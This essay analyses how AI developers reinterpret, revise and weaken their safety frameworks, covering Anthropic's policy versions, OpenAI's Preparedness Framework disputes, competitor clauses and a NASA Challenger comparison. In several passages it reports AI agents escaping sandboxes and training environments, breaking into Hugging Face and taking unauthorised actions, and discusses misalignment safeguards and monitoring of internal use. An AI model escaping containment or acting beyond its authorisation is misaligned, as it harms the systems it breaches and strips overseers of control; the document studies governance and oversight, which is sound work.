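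Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed the wording again on April 2. Under this version, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if AI capabilities as a whole advance twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and automated research is a plausible cause.

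In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling progress is far more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for chips and experiments.

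According to Anthropic, readers had pointed out that version 3.0 could mean either kind of doubling, and the company chose the one that takes longer to reach. That choice is a little convenient for Anthropic, but it is also the more natural reading of "two years of progress" in one year, and Anthropic wrote it into the policy. However, version 3.1 also changes the baseline. It compares progress with what would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe, whereas version 3.0 used the years 2018 to 2024, which anyone can study. On the other hand, the new staff-replacement test gives models another way to cross the threshold, and it could apply before any acceleration shows up.

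Anthropic wrote on its updates page that these changes did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the changelog, it wrote that they were mostly clarifications but that the revision to the research threshold involved "some substantive changes". The changelog's description is more accurate and, again, less prominent.

Anthropic revised the policy twice more by the end of May. Version 3.2 made it stricter by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body of trustees that the board consults about amendments, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", a reason too brief to check. Anthropic published a marked-up comparison with each version, but three revisions in eight weeks are still a lot for outsiders to keep up with, particularly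 as the policy lets Anthropic publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

### Thresholds that seem to leave no room

A company can reinterpret even a numerical threshold by disputing which models it covers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI adopted a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. This argument is weak, because a coding model that edits files and runs commands can do more harm by deceiving its user than a chatbot that can do neither.

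Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a well-known reasoning test. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said the mode ran on, scored 31.1 per cent. An increase that large seems clearly material. Google later mentioned further evaluations, which make sense only if someone there doubted that the old ones were enough.

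### What OpenAI stopped tracking

In April 2025, OpenAI limited its Preparedness Framework to risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It defined "severe" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

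OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the new criteria. It made nuclear and radiological risks a "Research Category", which it studies without the thresholds and required safeguards it applies to the categories it tracks. The company argued that building a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials and classified knowledge, and that nobody can study the risk fully without access to that knowledge. It also split the old category of "model autonomy". It kept tracking a model's ability to improve AI, but made "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, a Research Category.

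The day after the change, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the company's reasons for removing persuasion unconvincing and recalled that the first version had set a Critical threshold for a model able to persuade almost anyone. Such a model could plausibly do severe harm, though perhaps not all at once, and OpenAI now required that the harm be immediate or irreversible.

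OpenAI also removed the "Low" and "Medium" risk levels, which it said had not affected its decisions. Mowshowitz regretted this because the full scale had helped people think about how dangerous a model was before it reached "High".

Much of this was open revision by the usual signs, since OpenAI published the changes with reasons and no model seems to have been about to trigger the rules on persuasion or nuclear weapons. The replacements were weaker, however, because a usage policy or a research programme doesn't stop a release. The decision about long-range autonomy seemed the most technical of the changes. OpenAI thought, probably correctly, that the threats were not yet understood well enough to track. Ten months later, because of that decision, OpenAI had no proper test for the one capability at issue in a dispute.

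### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, and thereby breaking a new California law.

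These safeguards protect against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. They matter for a model with strong hacking skills because it might break out of the systems meant to contain it.

The dispute is about the row for High cybersecurity capability in a table in OpenAI's framework. The safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and contains no other condition. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to bypass its controls could compromise its ability "to track and mitigate all other risks".

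The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, so that High cyber capability and large-scale internal use are enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI applied the condition in the risk column to the safeguards column as well, so that a model must also have long-range autonomy. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant the narrower reading and would make this clearer in a future version.

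There is a case for OpenAI's reading. Safeguards exist to address risks, and the only misalignment risk in that row depends on autonomy. A model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to plan an escape. International lawyers also read a phrase in its context and in light of its purpose.

The rest of the framework supports the Midas Project's reading, though. It lists several claims that OpenAI might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI could therefore have argued in a safeguards report that the model could not act alone for long enough to do severe harm, and had the Safety Advisory Group review the evidence. On this reading, lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, but OpenAI treated it as a reason the requirement did not apply.

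A second table, on research categories, doesn't help OpenAI's case much either. In the row on long-range autonomy, the company's potential response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". If that line applies only to autonomous models, it already covers autonomous models with High cyber skills, and the disputed words in the first table add little. If it applies to all models, GPT-5.3-Codex needed a report regardless of its autonomy.

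*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before anything depended on how the new framework was interpreted, described cyber as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". It was discussing the cyber threshold, not the autonomy condition, so it only modestly supports the broader reading. After the release, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

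Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company still had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the world in benchmarks of autonomous work. The system card also reports that American government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making new discoveries on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes it hard to assert confidently that the model could not run an entire attack without direction, though it does not prove that it could.

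OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards for that too, by its own reading of its commitments. The most likely explanation for the difference is that OpenAI had the safeguards for cybersecurity but not for autonomy. It had already built monitors and access rules against malicious users. When the model was used internally, however, OpenAI reviewed its activity only afterwards, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

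OpenAI also had time to amend the text. In the November 2025 system card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, it predicted that its models would reach the High cyber threshold "in the near future". An amendment in December would have drawn criticism, but critics could have responded before a release depended on it. Instead, OpenAI disclosed its narrower reading in a note deep in a safety report, on the day it first relied on that reading. This is the clearest case of reinterpretation among the changes described here. OpenAI gave a reason for the reading but did not replace the lost safeguard with anything equally strong.

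In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented these same misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored every internal run in which models used tools. The break-in involved other models, so it can't settle what the framework required in February, but it does show that the danger behind the disputed line was real.

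### What OpenAI halted in August 2026

OpenAI's conduct in August is the best evidence that companies don't always interpret their thresholds in their own favor. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. No outsider had forced OpenAI to reveal the result, and it chose the stricter reading of an uncertain result even though that meant pausing some of its own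 work.

OpenAI paused training before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also linked the slowdown to a model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was supposed to work. OpenAI held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on August 28. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and, in the same announcement, declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, so by the time the rating became official it blocked neither training nor release.

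For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read strictly, this means all development, but OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls and let the rest continue, including smaller training runs. A defender could argue that the new controls supplied the missing standard, so work that met them could go on, and that the requirement did not strictly apply while the rating was only a possibility. Both arguments are reasonable, but OpenAI decides whether to accept them, as it did with the argument about autonomy in February.

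OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, eleven days after it could no longer rule that level out, OpenAI still described the update as future work. It had not promised to update the framework first, but the delay meant it would be writing its rules for Critical models while developing a model that might be Critical.

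Even so, OpenAI behaved much better in August than in February. It disclosed a doubtful result at once, accepted delays and added safeguards before release. It is less certain how much of this the framework caused, because the break-in would have given any company reason to pause and investigate. In late September OpenAI again paused training on its most powerful models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the pause to another escape, this time from a restricted training environment.

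## Clauses that lower safeguards when rivals do less

Several companies' safety frameworks make their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. The plainest form is the competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. A company with such a clause may not need to reinterpret a threshold it finds inconvenient. It can use the clause and say it has kept its commitment, because the commitment included the exception.

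These clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. If a rival sells a model that will help anyone make a pathogen, an attacker will use that model, so a second company's refusals protect hardly anybody and lose it customers. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, provided the two models are about equally capable and equally easy to get.

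A rival's carelessness is a poor reason for a company to lower its safeguards against losing control of its own model, because it does not make that model any safer. If five companies each ran an independent 2 per cent risk of losing control, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. Each company adds about the same amount to that total, however careless the other four are. A competitor clause that covers this danger can therefore let a company drop safeguards that would still reduce the overall risk.

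### Anthropic's footnote

A footnote in Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example, in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it. AI also had to be useful in stopping it. The exception was close to self-defence, with conditions about as strict as Webster's.

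In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, which had applied only when the other developer was a bad actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe. The new version applied to any developer that created a serious risk because it "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. An ordinary competitor could fit that description. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

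METR had recommended an exception of this kind in 2023, when it introduced the idea of safety frameworks. Under METR's version, a company would first exhaust its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Under Anthropic's version, the lobbying could come after the decision.

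Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, has no such footnote, because Anthropic no longer makes the promise the footnote qualified. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language and the commitment to pause. It now divides its safeguards into plans it will carry out whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse. Protecting model weights from state hackers is now only a recommendation, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations.

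Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it might lower if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of top researchers. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as its lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. It also promises a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard a rival has that it could adopt at similar cost, though this effort need not include a delay.

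This leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The burden of proof has also moved. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic needed grounds for thinking a rival careless before it could lower its safeguards, whereas under version 3.0 it has to wait for its safeguards to catch up only if it has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are.

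These promises also depend on how Anthropic defines a highly capable model, and it has adjusted that definition more than once. In July 2026 it specified that steady overall progress would not count as dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Version 3.0 does add a check on arguments from marginal risk. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. When Anthropic relies on the argument because it considers the industry's overall risk high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' in the report and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

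### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer produces a model with High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It set itself four conditions:

- it must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
- it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
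- it must acknowledge the change publicly;
- it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is better drafted than any other company's, and because OpenAI must acknowledge a change, it can't use the clause quietly. But the condition about overall risk is strictest when OpenAI would be among the first to follow a rival in lowering safeguards, and it becomes easier to meet as more companies do so. Once one unprotected model is available, a second adds less danger, and a fifth adds very little.

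Google DeepMind made its whole framework conditional. In the February 2025 version, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It did not specify what event would release it from the safeguards, or promise to announce if that happened. Anthropic took a similar position a year later and explained it much more fully.

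Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, meaning one that people could not bring about with the tools they already have. Once a rival releases a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model is no longer unique, so the threshold can rise without Meta amending the framework, invoking an exception or telling anyone.

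All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop when a risk stays above the threshold and make no exception for careless rivals. A company could answer that it sets its own thresholds and may count only the risk it adds to the world. The Seoul text probably allows this, but a government that thought it had secured a firm limit in 2024 would be surprised to learn that the limit depends on what the least careful developer does.

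### A cascade among five companies

Competitor clauses make each company's promises depend on what its rivals do. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this kind of dependence, with riots as his main example. Each person in a crowd joins once a certain number of others have, and that number differs from person to person.

Suppose five AI companies each lower their safeguards once a certain number of the others have done so. That number is 0 for Company A, 1 for B, 2 for C, 3 for D and 4 for E. A lowers its safeguards first, which leads B to do the same. Two companies have now lowered their safeguards, so C follows, then D, then E. All five end up with lower safeguards, although E would have kept its own if only three others had lowered theirs.

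If B's number changes from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, A still lowers its safeguards, but no other company does. B and C are each waiting for two companies to lower theirs and see only one, and D and E are waiting for even more.

The average number has risen only from 2 to 2.2, yet four companies now keep their safeguards instead of none. Two almost identical industries can have very different outcomes, so the number of companies that lowered their safeguards is a poor guide to how committed the companies were. The outcome also depends heavily on which company is firm. If E had resolved never to lower its safeguards and B had kept its original number, the other four would still have lowered theirs.

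The model treats safeguards as either present or absent, whereas real ones come in degrees. Suppose that on some scale all five companies start at 80 and A drops to 40. A company that follows OpenAI's clause must stay above A, but it could still drop to 41. The clause would prevent a race to levels below A's, but it would let everyone end up close to A. The model also counts every company equally, although a laboratory with the strongest AI model puts more pressure on its competitors than three laboratories that are a year behind. Finally, a new company that never had safeguards could set off the same sequence, even if A had not lowered its own.

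Companies in the model also know exactly what their rivals have done. Karnofsky says that Anthropic finds it very hard to learn the state of its competitors' safeguards, and often even of their models. A company could therefore lower its safeguards in response to something a rival never did. It could also lower them because of what it expects rivals to do. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones go on, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. If companies respond to what they expect of each other, a cascade can begin without any company like A.

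The same model can also raise safeguards, with companies adding them once enough of their rivals have them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a version of this that he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also draws its competitors into a race for more powerful AI. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

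### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic defends its rewrite of the policy as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining the safeguards for future models so loosely that it would easily comply, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. It chose to withdraw the promise openly instead of reinterpreting it.

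Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company alone would probably backfire in present political conditions. He expects the evidence of danger to stay ambiguous for a long time, so the company that paused would look deluded or alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. Some rivals are close enough behind to see the pause as an opportunity. He also argues that a company in the lead is more believable when it proposes that everyone slow down, as a chess player who is winning can credibly offer a draw. He accepts that pausing alone might one day be right, but doubts that anyone could write down the conditions in advance.

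In June 2026, Anthropic again said that one company's pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A useful pause would require several leading laboratories to agree on what would start and end it and who would oversee it.

Critics answer that Anthropic knew from the start that its competitors might not stop. They argue that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic dropped its promise as that moment approached. One critic, who had pressed the company on this for years, wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that outsiders should hold it to account. None of those employees had said that the commitment depended on other companies making it too. The critic exempted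 Karnofsky, whose account had been consistent, from this criticism.

An Anthropic researcher whose past statements had come up in the argument replied that the old policy did state clearly when the company would pause. That claim described the policy's text and did not mean the text would never change. The critic answered that people who can change a commitment whenever they like have not committed to anything. Karnofsky suspected the complaints had some truth, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made plans based on those promises.

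The footnotes are only a partial defense of Anthropic. They show that the pause commitment was always conditional, which anyone who read the whole policy could have known. But Anthropic did not invoke the 2024 footnote. To do so, it would have had to conclude that another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then acknowledge the danger. Instead, it removed the whole commitment before that condition was met, and said that the situation it was worried about lay in the future.

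No public evidence shows that the old policy required Anthropic to pause in February 2026, and Karnofsky did not think that the catastrophic risk from existing systems was high. Critics therefore overstate their case if they mean that Anthropic refused a pause it already faced. But Karnofsky also wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, capabilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. He thought that providing this protection might have required a pause of years. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it could be tested, after concluding that it would probably not want to keep it.

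Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, began with a mostly negative view of version 3.0 and ended with a more positive one. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pause commitment and actually paused, and by its own account lost its influence. It could have kept the commitment and used its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to describe its own contribution to the risk as small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, as it did, which is the option they prefer. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

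They also think Anthropic could have made further binding commitments that didn't depend on anyone else, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain level. They argue that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. They also find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments it retained.

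Their comparison leaves out the option of a limited pause. Karnofsky's objection is strongest against stopping for years to build defences that may not be achievable, and much weaker against a promise to wait a fixed number of weeks when a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Such a promise would not have made the most dangerous models safe, but Anthropic could have kept it without giving up its place in the industry.

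Anthropic was not the only company to retreat. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported in its AI Safety Index that four companies had weakened their pause pledges. This could be a cascade, in which companies weakened their pledges because others had, or the companies could have responded separately to the same commercial pressure and lack of regulation. The order of events does not settle which explanation is right. Anthropic widened its footnote in October 2024, Google DeepMind and Meta published their conditional frameworks in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. The later companies may have imitated the earlier ones, but they may also have drawn on METR, which had recommended an exception of this kind to everyone in 2023.

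Several developers have weakened their pledges to pause, so another that drops its pledge can now point to them, and one that still promises to pause even if its rivals continue looks odd.

### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced a delay that no commitment required. News reports differed on what it had delayed. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a pause in a model's release. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) did the same, but the article said the company had pushed back training. Lotz and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) both reported a delay in training.

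Amodei's essay shows that Anthropic delayed training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model" by six weeks or more, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The confusion probably came from another passage, which Johnson quotes, about separate decisions to hold back the general release of some new models until the classifiers that catch misuse were better, and to limit the use of one model inside the company.

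Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He also said no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Those transfers make it less likely that the delay was only for show, because they take people off the next model indefinitely.

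Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside Anthropic would probably expose it if it were using the announcement as cover. The risk of exposure deters only outright deception, though, and a company can sincerely announce a delay that happens to fall at a convenient time.

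Anthropic had less to lose from the delay than it would have had a year earlier. OpenAI, its closest American rival, had also lost time by interrupting its own training in August and again in September. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading cannot show that investors liked the delay, but the delay evidently did not drive the share price down. Anthropic was also under pressure from people who had once supported it. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Amodei's stated reasons may still have been true, but these circumstances make the decision weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if its rivals were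 pulling ahead and nobody was watching.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought it did not go far enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and would therefore require an agreement with China. Six weeks is very little by comparison. Amodei still considers a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

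### Discretion in place of a promise

Before this delay, in the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic therefore paused or postponed training twice within a year of dropping its pause commitment, though it is not known to have done so while the commitment was in force.

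This supports Karnofsky's view that a company without a rigid rule may behave more cautiously than the rule would have required. The old policy tied a pause to specific thresholds. In November, Anthropic acted because it had decided that its next model needed better security and alignment. It did not have to prove that a threshold had been crossed, and no one had a reason to deny a crossing to avoid a ruinous pause. Anthropic had reserved this freedom in April, when it added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments did not cover.

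But Anthropic explained that addition as a clarification that it "remained free" to pause, a freedom every company has. If Anthropic had started pretraining in November as planned, it would have broken no promise, so staff would have had no violation to report and outsiders no text to cite against the company. A discretionary pause is evidence of good judgement on one occasion, but little evidence of what the company will do next time, when different people may be in charge or the race may be closer.

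Discretion also does less than a specific public commitment to stop a cascade. Suppose company B has publicly promised to keep its safeguards until two rivals have lowered theirs. Company C then knows that B won't lower its safeguards just because company A has, and can plan on that basis. If B says only that it will use its judgement, C has to guess, and a nervous company may guess that B is about to lower its safeguards too. A pause B made last year would reassure C, but less than a commitment B would be embarrassed to break.

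Amodei wrote that Anthropic would require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training the next generation of models, but the passage announcing the November delay does not define that standard. In January Anthropic will decide whether its progress is satisfactory, and outsiders will have no stated criteria for disputing that decision. The company could fix this by stating beforehand what it must achieve before training begins, which would not require promising to pause for years.

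In the same essay, Anthropic did adopt one numerical rule. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had waited. But Amodei describes the rule as an experiment, and Anthropic will decide which models advance the frontier.

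## Small departures that become normal, and how they are measured

Most safety commitments, unlike Anthropic's 14-day rule, contain no number, and practice can slip a little at a time without anyone deciding to change the policy. Sociologists have studied this gradual slippage in other organisations, most closely at NASA.

### Damage that NASA learned to accept

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle. Each consisted of stacked segments, and at every joint two rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping. In January 1986 one of these joints failed and destroyed the shuttle *Challenger*, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. When it did, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

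On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster rocket joint. Officials did not discuss this when they reviewed the next flight. After a flight in February 1984 damaged O-rings in two joints, Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. It pointed to a laboratory test in which an O-ring missing 0.095 inches still held, and NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5 per cent. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas got past a main O-ring and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol said this was "not desirable but is acceptable".

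On a flight that April, a ring eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. The backup ring also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, imposed a launch constraint, which was meant to block further flights until engineers had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and, by his own account, for *Challenger*'s last. In December a Thiokol engineer proposed taking the problem off NASA's tracking list, although nobody had fixed it. He later told the Commission that he did so because he had been asked to.

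In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision made the phrase well known, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The original design allowed for no damage, but NASA's engineers compared each flight's damage with what earlier flights had survived. Vaughan explains that the damage didn't alarm them more because a bad flight was often followed by a better one, so they thought they had fixed the problem. They also attributed some of the worst damage to freak conditions that were unlikely to recur. Eventually damage was so common that the engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

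The Commission judged NASA more harshly, concluding that it had accepted growing risks because it "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejects the comparison, writing that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people it was safe to fly (reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Her account fits the managers better than it fits Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who warned in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Some people never accepted the new standard but could not get it reversed.

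Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's structure hides a problem that nobody is trying to hide. In February 1985, Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the rings mentioned the cold, but it reached NASA headquarters as a one-page chart that left this out. On the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, because they had left out the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above, and *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F.

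NASA reformed itself after the *Challenger* accident, but for years it accepted that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch, and in 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia*. Vaughan reports that the Commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and the office's local branches still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

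### Policies kept for show

The people Vaughan studied believed they were following the rules. An organisation can also keep a rule mainly because outsiders expect one. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies to look legitimate and then keep them separate from daily work. They called this decoupling.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that an organisation can also follow its policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. Hospital staff might depart from policy by leaving a new hygiene checklist blank, but they might also fill it in every time without infections falling. Bromley and Powell thought this second problem was becoming more common, because outside monitoring pushes organisations to do what they have announced, whether or not it helps. Anthropic's yearly outside review checks procedures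 and not results, so it could detect that staff were skipping a procedure, but not that the procedure didn't work.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Citing eight people familiar with the matter, the newspaper also reported that tests had fewer resources and were less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" in its headline came from someone who was testing OpenAI's models at the time.

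OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson referred to the newly published version of the company's Preparedness Framework. Under that version, OpenAI relies on automated tests to keep up with frequent releases, with slower examinations by experts where needed.

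This answer is reasonable but incomplete. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and many later releases were modest updates that didn't need six months of testing. Calendar time is also a crude measure of effort. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming, about a month's work for thirty people. But automated tests mostly look for dangers somebody has already thought of, and testers need time to find the others.

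OpenAI broke no public promise by shortening its tests, because neither the White House commitments nor its own framework set a minimum length. The 2025 framework doesn't set one either, so the company remains free to shorten them again. An uneventful release after a short test makes the next short test easier to defend, much as a safe landing made the next launch easier to defend at NASA. NASA could recover its boosters from the sea and measure the damage, but a hurried test leaves nothing comparable to inspect, so if testers miss a dangerous ability, the company may not find out until someone uses it.

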